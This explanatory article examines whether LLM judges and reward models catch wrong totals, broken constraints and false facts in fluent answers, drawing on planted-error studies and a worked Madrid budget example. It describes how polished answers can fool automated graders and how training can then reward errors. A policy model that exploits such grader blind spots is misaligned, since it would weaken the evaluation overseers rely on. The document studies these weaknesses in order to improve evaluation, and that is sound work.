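# Do LLM judges catch arithmetic errors, broken constraints and factual mistakes in fluent answers?

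## How automated judges score answers and what they can miss

An automated judge is a program that scores text written by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers turned to such judges because human evaluation is slow and costly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stand-in for human raters. A fluent answer can still contain figures that contradict each other, ignore something the user asked for, or state a false fact. Researchers disagree about how often judges fail to mark such answers down, and why.

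There are two kinds of automated judge. An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model (LLM) instructed to grade. It reads a question and an answer, then writes a score or a verdict, often with an explanation. A reward model outputs only a number. To build one, developers remove a language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into words, and train the rest to give a question and its answer a single score.

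Leaderboards use judges to rank models. A developer can also generate several answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering training data as another use. During training, the model that is learning (the policy) writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge misses wrong totals, a leaderboard ranks some models too high, and training repeatedly rewards the policy for getting totals wrong.

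### What the judge sees

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Single-answer scoring takes fewer judgments, but they note that it can miss small differences in quality, so that two slightly different answers may both get a 7, and that scores can shift when a developer changes the judge. In pairwise comparison, some judges also favor whichever answer comes first, which is called position bias, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice with the order reversed.

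Reward models fall between the two formats. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each answer separately and the higher score wins, so the model never compares the answers directly.

The judge can also be given a reference answer, which is a known correct answer for comparison, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A reference answer suits a math problem with one result, but Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* that it is not feasible for many open-ended requests. They planted known errors in good answers to see whether the verdict changed, and they added a rubric to the prompt and asked for one overall score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer practice of asking for a yes or no on each criterion separately, and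 some developers use those verdicts as rewards in training. In *IF-RewardBench*, a test of judges on instruction-following, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) turn such verdicts into a score by taking the share of constraints that an answer meets, so an answer that meets four out of five scores 0.8.

### What a reward model's training rewards

A reward model learns from comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the pairs:

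$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score for that answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores represents the log odds that a human labeler prefers the chosen answer. When the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer scores 3 points higher, the probability rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05.

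In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. If a labeler had preferred the correct sentence to the long wrong one, the loss would be 0.79, worse than a coin flip, and training would push the scores toward the right order. If the labeler had preferred the long wrong sentence, the loss would be 0.61, and training would widen the gap in favor of the error.

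The formula has no term for truth and rewards agreement with whoever labeled the data. An error counts against an answer only if labelers catch it and the other answer doesn't share it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. What labelers look for also depends on their instructions. For cases where criteria conflicted, the InstructGPT team told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

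The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

### A weekend in Madrid

Suppose a user asks for a weekend in Madrid for under $600. The reply is friendly, well organized, and sets out the costs in a table:

| Item | Cost |
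|---|---|
| Train fares | $180 |
| Meals | $145 |
| Museums and tours | $95 |
| Hotel | $210 |
| Total | $580 |

Below the table, the reply recommends the Prado, Spain's main national art museum, and adds that it opened in 1919.

A judge has to add up the column to catch the wrong total. The first two items, $180 and $145, make $325, the tours bring the sum to $420, and the hotel brings it to $630, which is $50 more than the table's last row. This is an internal inconsistency, meaning that two parts of one answer cannot both be true, so a judge needs no outside knowledge to find it.

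To catch the broken budget, a judge must also compare the correct total with the user's limit. The trip costs $630, which is $30 over the $600 limit, but the answer gives the total as $580. A judge that compares the stated total with the limit without checking the addition will mark the constraint as met and miss both errors.

The Prado opened in 1819, not 1919, but a judge cannot detect the error by rereading because nothing in the request or the table contradicts 1919. The judge has to know the year, look it up, or have it in a reference answer.

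The judging format makes some of these checks easier and others harder. In a pairwise comparison, a rival reply might list the same four items and give the correct total of $630. A judge that does not add up the items will prefer the reply with the false total, because only that plan appears to fit the budget. A reference itinerary that mentioned 1819 would expose the wrong date, but it would probably list a different hotel at a different price, so it could not be used to check the total. A rubric line such as "the trip costs less than $600" directs the judge to the budget, but the judge can mark it as met after reading only the last row. With the line "the items add up to the stated total", the judge would have to do the addition. Few rubric writers would think to include the year the Prado opened, since the user never asked about it.

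### How researchers measure judges

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better answer. A judge that gets 150 of 200 pairs right scores 75%, while guessing would score 50%. The measure ignores how large the margin is, so the reward model in the Schrödinger example gets full credit for putting the correct sentence ahead of the short error by a hundredth of a point. It got the pair with the longer error wrong, so it scores one out of two.

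The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct. If a judge grades 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and accepts 19 of the right ones and 52 of the wrong ones, it passes 71% of all answers and has a false acceptance rate of 65% (52 out of 80). Zhou (2026) reports similar numbers in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where a small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and then graded its own answers. About 21% of the answers were right, but the model accepted 72% of all answers and 65% of the wrong ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges that served as graders in training accepted between 18% and 55% of wrong answers at their default settings. The rate means little without the share of right answers accepted, because a judge that rejects everything has a false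 acceptance rate of zero.

For constraints, researchers use F1, which combines precision (the share of the violations flagged by the judge that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that it flags). Suppose a set of answers follows 15 constraints and violates 5, and the judge flags two violations, one of them correctly. It is right about 15 of the 20 constraints, or 75%, but finds only one of the five violations. F1 on violated constraints is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that doubled number plus the false flags and the missed violations, which gives 2/(2 + 1 + 4), or 0.29. The same judgments give an F1 of 0.85 on the followed constraints. Wen and colleagues found nearly the same gap in their benchmark, where answers follow 74.6% of constraints. The judge Qwen-2.5-72B scored an F1 of 0.84 on followed constraints and 0.25 on violated ones.

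Kendall correlation measures how well a judge ranks several answers. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a judge that reverses one pair scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.6 means the judge put one pair in five in the wrong order.

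### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

Evaluators usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Part of GPT-4's figure comes from easy pairs. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far stronger. The answers came from models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and a judge can choose between those two without checking any arithmetic.

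Agreement of this sort reveals little about how well a judge detects errors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, which uses the human preferences from the 2023 study, and on JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct. Four of their judges show the problem:

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench |
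|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

These judges differ by less than two points on human preference but by about thirty on correctness. The best judges are now very good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in such pairs, but you could not identify them from their MT-Bench scores.

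Overall accuracy is especially misleading when violations are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 answers, 83 of which contain violations. One judge was right 90% of the time and missed 36 violations, while the other was right 85% of the time and missed 20. Choosing by overall accuracy would favor the judge that missed more violations. A judge that approved every answer without checking it would score higher than both, at 92%.

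Averages across skills can mislead in the same way. The top reward model on Malik and colleagues' leaderboard averaged 84.1% across six areas but scored 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Another model averaged 76.7% but scored 37.2% on precise instructions, where guessing among four answers would score 25%.

How closely a judge agrees with people can depend on which people rate the answers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two panels' ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. If the people rating the Madrid reply did not add up the column either, the judge's failure to add it up would count as agreement.

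Researchers have offered three explanations for the errors that judges miss. Zhou argues that judges score how plausible an answer looks, so a neat table with a believable total passes. Another explanation is that judges cannot detect mistakes on questions they would get wrong themselves, such as a sum or the date the Prado opened. Finally, judges may be able to catch these errors but check only what their instructions tell them to check.

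## The view that judges reward answers that look correct

If judges score how plausible an answer looks, as Zhou argues, an error should lower the score only when it changes how the answer looks. A sentence that wrongly dates the Prado to 1919 reads as well as one with the right year, so the score should not change. Scrambled sentences should lower it, because a reader can notice them without knowing any dates or doing any sums. Planted-error tests can check this prediction because they change only one thing in an answer.

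Most of the case for this view rests on a 2024 planted-error study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, who called their test FBI (finding blind spots with an interpretable checklist). The judges it tested are several generations old, so its miss rates don't describe current ones.

### How the FBI study planted errors

The researchers assembled 500 prompts, taking most from public test sets and writing others themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo answered the prompts and then rewrote its answers to insert errors of 22 kinds, grouped under four abilities:

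| Ability | Flawed answers | Kinds of planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | Bad grammar, misspelling, inconsistent tone or terms, wrong order of events or steps, incoherence, vagueness |
| Factual accuracy | 483 | Related but wrong fact, wrong name, added false fact, changed number, reversed claim, deleted key fact |
| Instruction following | 379 | Doing less than asked, doing more than asked, ignored format, ignored sequence, unfounded assumption |
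| Reasoning | 494 | Miscalculation, miscopied number, wrong final answer after correct working, wrong units, wrong formula |

Seventeen graduate students compared the edits with the original answers, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They could approve an edit as an error only if they thought it should lower the answer's score. Edits they considered harmless became controls, along with paraphrases from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the study's 2,400 edits, 516 are controls and 1,884 are errors.

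The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically to grade. In single-answer scoring, a judge missed an error if it scored the flawed answer no lower than the original. In pairwise comparison, it had to pick the original in both presentation orders, so a tie counted as a miss. When the researchers supplied a reference answer, they used the original, and a judge missed the error if it gave the flawed answer full marks.

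### What GPT-4-Turbo missed

The table shows the share of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed under five of the eleven prompts. The last column gives the share of harmless edits that changed its verdict or kept the answer from getting full marks, so lower is better.

| Format | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
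| Score with rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Comparison with explanation | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 26% |
| Comparison on a named quality | 64% | 44% | 59% | 27% | 29% |
| Score against the original | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

With the plain scoring prompt, the judge missed 904 of the 1,884 errors (48%). With a rubric, it missed 1,268 (67%). Doddapaneni and colleagues suggested that extra criteria may make a judge more thorough without helping it detect subtle errors.

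The scoring scale is a simpler possible explanation. The rubric prompts used a scale of 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction, although widening it to 5 helped only slightly. With the plain prompt, the judge also changed its score on 29% of the harmless edits, so some of its catches were probably noise. It caught 46% of the errors in factual answers, 17 points more than its rate on harmless edits. With the rubric prompt, it caught only 27% of those errors but changed its score on just 4% of harmless edits, a gap of 23 points. This comparison is rough because the rates for harmless edits cover all four abilities together. Still, it suggests that the rubric made the judge less sensitive to all edits, and not necessarily worse at telling errors from harmless changes.

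The appendix breaks the misses down by kind of error. These five are the closest to the faults in the Madrid reply:

| Planted error | Score with explanation | Score with rubric | Comparison on a named quality | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 23% | 32% | 27% | 4% |
| Final answer contradicts the working | 44% | 49% | 23% | 1% |
| Changed number in a factual answer | 59% | 77% | 39% | 8% |
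| Ignored format or similar constraint | 58% | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Did less than the user asked | 43% | 92% | 43% | 32% |

In the contradicted final answers, as with the false total of $580, the working was right and only the last result was wrong. The judge could have found the error by comparing the two, but under the plain prompt it missed 43 of 97 such errors, nearly twice its miss rate for miscalculations. Two of the other judges did worse, with Claude 3 Opus missing 62 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missing 60.

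Some of the long-form results also fit the view. GPT-4-Turbo missed only 9 of 91 incoherent answers, where the problem is easy to see, but 53 of 71 answers with events or steps in the wrong order. Misspellings are harder to explain, because they are also easy to see and it missed 80 of 100. Perhaps one typo in a long answer does not change the overall impression, or the judge detected it but did not lower the score for such a minor error. The students who vetted the edits thought these errors should lower the score, but many users would consider them too minor.

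When the judge missed an error in pairwise comparison, it usually called a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. When the prompt named the quality to compare, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the flawed answer in both orders in only 5 of 1,803 cases, excluding answers built on an unfounded assumption about the request. Those answers beat the original in 62 of 81 cases.

Showing the judge the original answer nearly eliminated missed reasoning errors. This reference was unusually helpful because it differed from the flawed answer only in the planted error, so a judge could find the mistake by comparing the two. The measure was also lenient, since it counted any deduction from full marks as a catch. Llama 3 70B missed almost nothing this way, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits. Prometheus 2 also saw the original, along with a rubric for the task, but still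 gave full marks to 62% of the answers with factual errors.

### Errors noticed but not penalized

A judge can mention a mistake in its explanation without changing its score. Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check the explanations for the 904 errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed under the plain prompt, and it identified 140 (15%) that mentioned a mistake. The share was higher for numerical errors, at 15 of 34 missed miscalculations and 16 of 43 contradicted final answers. When the prompt told the judge to grade factual answers for made-up content, 111 of the 356 explanations for missed errors mentioned a mistake.

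These counts are approximate because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one. But they are some evidence against the claim that judges never check. In these cases, the judge seems to have found something wrong and then given the score that the answer would have received anyway. This is still consistent with a weaker version of the view, in which the judge may check the answer but bases the score on its general impression.

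Newer judges also sometimes name the key error in an answer and still score it too high. This happens in two of the worked examples in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares automated grades with expert grades on students' math solutions. The paper attributes this more to how the judge turns its findings into points than to poor error detection. It describes the judge as lenient when a solution seems to be heading the right way or ends at the correct answer. The examples show that the problem also occurs in judges newer than GPT-4-Turbo, but they don't show how common it is.

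How judges use their scales may explain part of this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected answers in its pairs an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. Because so many scores were near the top, ties were frequent. Scores also varied when a judge rated the same answer ten times, with at least one rating in five differing from the most common score. That much rounding and noise can hide a planted error that deserves a half-point deduction.

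### Judges that agree for shallow reasons

Asking several judges and trusting them when they agree is a common safeguard, but it fails if they all respond to the same surface features. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that they often do. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on the scores for individual answers (0.72).

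Their main example is a pitch deck for a tutoring company in China. The deck projected annual revenue growth of 300%, and the judges gave it more than 9 out of 10. Gemini praised its formatting and "confident" projections. None of the judges mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021.

Song and colleagues then had each judge write down, before seeing an answer, what an expert would know about the task and which biases might mislead it. The judge then wrote its own rubric and graded against it. Claude lowered its score for the pitch deck to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Both recalled the ban and found that the figures for revenue per user did not match the claimed totals. Gemini still gave the deck 9.9.

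The new procedure cut the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 across answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement came largely from shared reactions to fluency, formatting and tone. The drop could also have come from judges grading against different criteria, which would lower agreement even if they still rewarded polish. When every judge wrote its rubric independently, the correlation was only about 0.24, and giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to about 0.62. The study has no human grades to show which scores were better.

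The pitch deck is stronger evidence because its figures contradict each other, which is an objective flaw. Two of the judges could find the flaw once the procedure changed. That result is equally consistent with a judge that goes by appearances and one that checks only what its instructions call for.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors instead of shared scores. The average correlation between the errors of ten judges was 0.21, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate frontier judges shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This pattern would appear if the judges all favored polished answers, but also if they all found the same questions hard.

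### A Polish law exam

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a sample case. The official committee and OpenAI's GPT-4o both graded the three judgments. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

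| Author of the judgment | Substance, committee (of 90) | Substance, GPT-4o | Language, committee (of 10) | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The gap was widest for the use of legal provisions, which was scored out of 30. The committee gave each of the three judgments 0, and GPT-4o gave each 28. The judgments cited articles that do not exist and misapplied real ones. The committee admitted that some of the writing looked professional at first glance. Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o graded surface characteristics.

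That explanation fits GPT-4.1's judgment better than Bielik's. Bielik is a small Polish model, and the committee found its text fragmentary and so terse that it was hard to understand. Bielik also dated the judgment before the appeal it was deciding. If GPT-4o rewarded polish, it should have scored this text well below the other two, but it gave it 85 out of 100 overall, against 88 and 90. GPT-4o seems more likely to be giving high marks to anything in roughly the right form. The study covers only three texts and one older LLM judge, so it cannot show how general the problem is.

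Later models did better, at least on one answer from the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 all flagged that the essay never cited the decisive legal provision, and they scored it between 5.5 and 6. Three human examiners disagreed on how much the omission mattered, giving it 1, 7 and 8.

### What newer judges catch

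Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the FBI test on models from 2025 or 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest substitute in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They had GPT-4o turn correct answers to questions in medicine, law, math and other subjects into short explanations, then plant an error in a second version. Seven judges had to choose between the two versions and could not declare a tie. On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most measures. Accuracy depends on which model plants the errors, since judges scored up to 40 points lower on pairs that Claude wrote.

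Li and colleagues also built a harder set of 139 pairs, with subtler errors. In the 39 pairs where the flawed answer contained an invented fact, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer 81% of the time, GPT-4o 42% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 27%. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o-mini's result is too low to be chance, even with so few pairs. The plausibility view predicts this preference for answers with invented facts, because a made-up detail can make an answer look better informed.

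The better judges had mostly overcome that weakness, but they struggled when the flawed answer left out a necessary qualification, which leaves no visible error in the text. Sonnet 4.5 picked the complete answer only 37% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the seven, picked it 57% of the time. In the FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo also missed 68 of 69 deleted facts when it graded with a rubric.

Longer work is harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested recent judges on AI research agents' work with a fault planted in one place. The best overall scores were 46% for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in tool use and 48% for faults in the final report.

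Very recent models can also be too lenient with a capable writer. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares verdicts on airline and retail conversations handled by two AI agents, one built on GPT-4o and one on a stronger Claude model. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted the Claude agent's failures as successes 17 to 23 percentage points more often than the GPT-4o agent's failures on the same tasks. A stronger agent's failures may look more like successes, or its mistakes may be smaller and harder to find. Another judge, GPT-6 Sol, was slightly more likely to accept the GPT-4o agent's failures.

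Judges can do much better when given precise instructions. In *DREAMS* (2025), a system that runs materials simulations, judges check each step against written rules. A later version tested five Claude models on 145 realistic steps, each either valid or containing one planted defect. Each model made between 4 and 17 errors, and the newest, Claude Fable 5, made the fewest. The developers had refined the rules through repeated testing, so this is close to a best case. Even so, a judge that went only by appearances could not have made so few errors.

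### Why reasoning errors stand out

Some of the FBI results count against the plausibility view. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 25% of reasoning errors but more than half of the errors in every other group. A wrong sum in a fluent solution does not change its tone, length or layout, yet it usually lowered the score.

An easy mistake such as "2 + 3 = 6" may look wrong to a judge without any checking, because a model trained to predict text assigns it a low probability. This defense of the view works only for familiar sums. For $180 + $145 + $95 + $210, a total of $580 looks about as likely as the correct $630, and a judge has to do the addition to tell them apart. Catching the error may then depend on whether the judge can add the numbers correctly.

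## Arithmetic errors and the view that judges miss what they cannot solve

Any current model can add four travel costs, but many of the answers that judges grade depend on an accounting rule or a long calculation. A judge that cannot work out the right answer has no reliable solution to check the given answer against, so it may grade by how well the answer reads. If this explains the missed errors, judges should grade accurately on questions they can answer correctly, and they should miss fewer errors as models improve.

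The trend fits this view, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better than the older GPT-4o at picking correct answers in Norman and colleagues' comparison. But newer models also follow instructions better and often reason at length before they answer, so the trend doesn't show that solving ability explains the improvement. A better test uses the same judge throughout and compares how well it judges answers to questions it can solve with how well it judges answers to those it cannot.

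### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test mostly on business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns a two-year phone lease that starts in April 2023, with a payment of $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct method spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. The lessee has paid only $3,000 and records the other $4,875 as owed. A judge that could not apply this rule might accept an answer that gave the expense as $3,000, the amount paid in 2023.

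The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, had six models answer all 200, and collected three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. An answer with any wrong part counted as wrong. They dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the human verdicts also showed which questions each judge could answer itself.

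In the pairwise part of the study, each pair contained one right and one wrong answer. The table shows how well four judges agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
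| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all four judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Giving Phi-4 a correct reference raised its agreement on those questions from −0.08 to 0.75. This is good evidence that it had graded badly because it lacked the right answer, and not just because the questions are harder for anyone to grade.

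A good reference can make up for a much weaker judge. In single-answer scoring, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, reached 0.52 and 0.13. The two judges failed on different questions, so the 0.56 and 0.13 are not strictly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues also conclude that the small judge with good references can beat the large one without them on the same answers.

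Judges need a correct reference, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as human-written references. Agreement (kappa) across the five judges was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the human references. When the researchers altered the human references to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 that judges reached with no reference. Bad references also occur in practice. The 40 MT-Bench questions came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of these were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

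This is the best evidence for the view, but solving ability does not explain all of it. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its agreement was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. Strict marking may explain part of the low agreement, since a judge might accept a small slip that the experts marked wrong. A model that answers correctly once may also fail on the next attempt. Even so, agreement should have been higher on questions the judge had solved.

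### Pairs of math solutions

Math allows a cleaner test because a program can check the final answer. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave eight open models two worked solutions to the same problem. Each model had to decide whether both were correct, neither was, or only one was, and in that case which one. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems, 74% on multiple-choice algebra and reasoning problems, and 61% on competition problems.

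The four best judges recognized more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct. They had the most trouble when both were wrong. A person can often reject a solution by finding one bad step without knowing how to finish the problem, but these judges apparently could not do this reliably. When both solutions are wrong, the judge would probably get the problem wrong too.

When exactly one solution was right, the verdict depended heavily on which model had written it. Judges' accuracy was sometimes nearly perfect when the stronger model was right, but often below 20% when the weaker one was. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of style, such as the order of parts of speech.

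That result seems to favor the view that judges reward plausible answers, but limited ability could also explain it. A problem that a weak model solves and a strong one gets wrong is unusual, and it may contain a trap that the judge also misses, especially if the judge resembles the stronger model. The style features are similarly ambiguous. They may indicate which model wrote a solution, and the better model is usually right, so a judge's verdicts could be predictable from style even if the judge ignores it.

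Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the ability view. Qwen 2.5 72B was the strongest solver among the models that wrote the solutions, yet the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B was the better judge on all three sets of problems. Using a judge to choose between two solutions also did not reliably raise the share of problems solved. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking the majority of the three answers worked better, so the judging prompt evidently left some of the model's ability unused.

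### A judge weaker than the models it grades

A weak judge can also distort a benchmark by rejecting correct answers. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and removed those that a judge could not check against an exact answer. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the remaining 4,181. The researchers then compared the verdicts of Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, with those of GPT-5 mini. Both judges saw the reference answers.

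Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini graded the answers instead of Omni-Judge. On the hardest problems, the accuracy scores Omni-Judge gave ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to about 4 points above, depending on the model being graded, so its mistakes did not cancel out in the ranking. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Excluding problems with faulty questions or references, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

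Usually Omni-Judge had misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4 the terms are 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The formulas agree for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's version because it looked different from the reference.

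Limited ability is clearly the problem here, though the judge failed to recognize a correct answer rather than missing an error. GPT-5 mini made a different kind of mistake on a problem that asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n where mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs and left out others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. Ballon and colleagues did not correct the faulty references before grading, so some of the answers still counted as errors may be correct.

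### Wrong solutions to problems the judge can solve

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to elementary math problems it could solve, which is evidence against the view that judges miss errors because they cannot solve the problems. They had two weak models answer ten problems and showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments. They counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

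With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times, and in many cases it made the same mistake as the answer it was grading. When GPT-4 instead solved each problem separately, before seeing the other models' answers, and then graded with its own solution as a reference, it failed 3 times.

The test is tiny and the model is long out of date, but the design is useful. The judge's failures fell from 14 to 3 while its ability stayed the same, so inability cannot account for most of them. GPT-4 could find the right answer on its own but failed to when it read a wrong one. This also helps explain the results in Krumdick and colleagues' study when judges used their own answers as references. A separate solution keeps the judge from being misled by the answer it is grading, but only if that solution is right.

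Judges can lean toward acceptance even when they are given the correct answer. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJury* (2026) tested sixteen small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions on eight benchmarks in math, science and general reasoning. The judges saw the correct answer each time, so the study does not measure whether they could have solved the problems. Phi-4, the best of them, gave one-word verdicts that matched a program's 90% of the time overall and 98% of the time on grade-school math.

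When the three best judges made an error, 60% to 65% of the time they had accepted a wrong answer. These figures may understate their bias toward accepting answers, because wrong answers can be in the minority. On the grade-school problems, for example, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time. If a judge grades 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and makes ten errors, six of which are accepting wrong answers, it has rejected 5% of the right answers but accepted 30% of the wrong ones.

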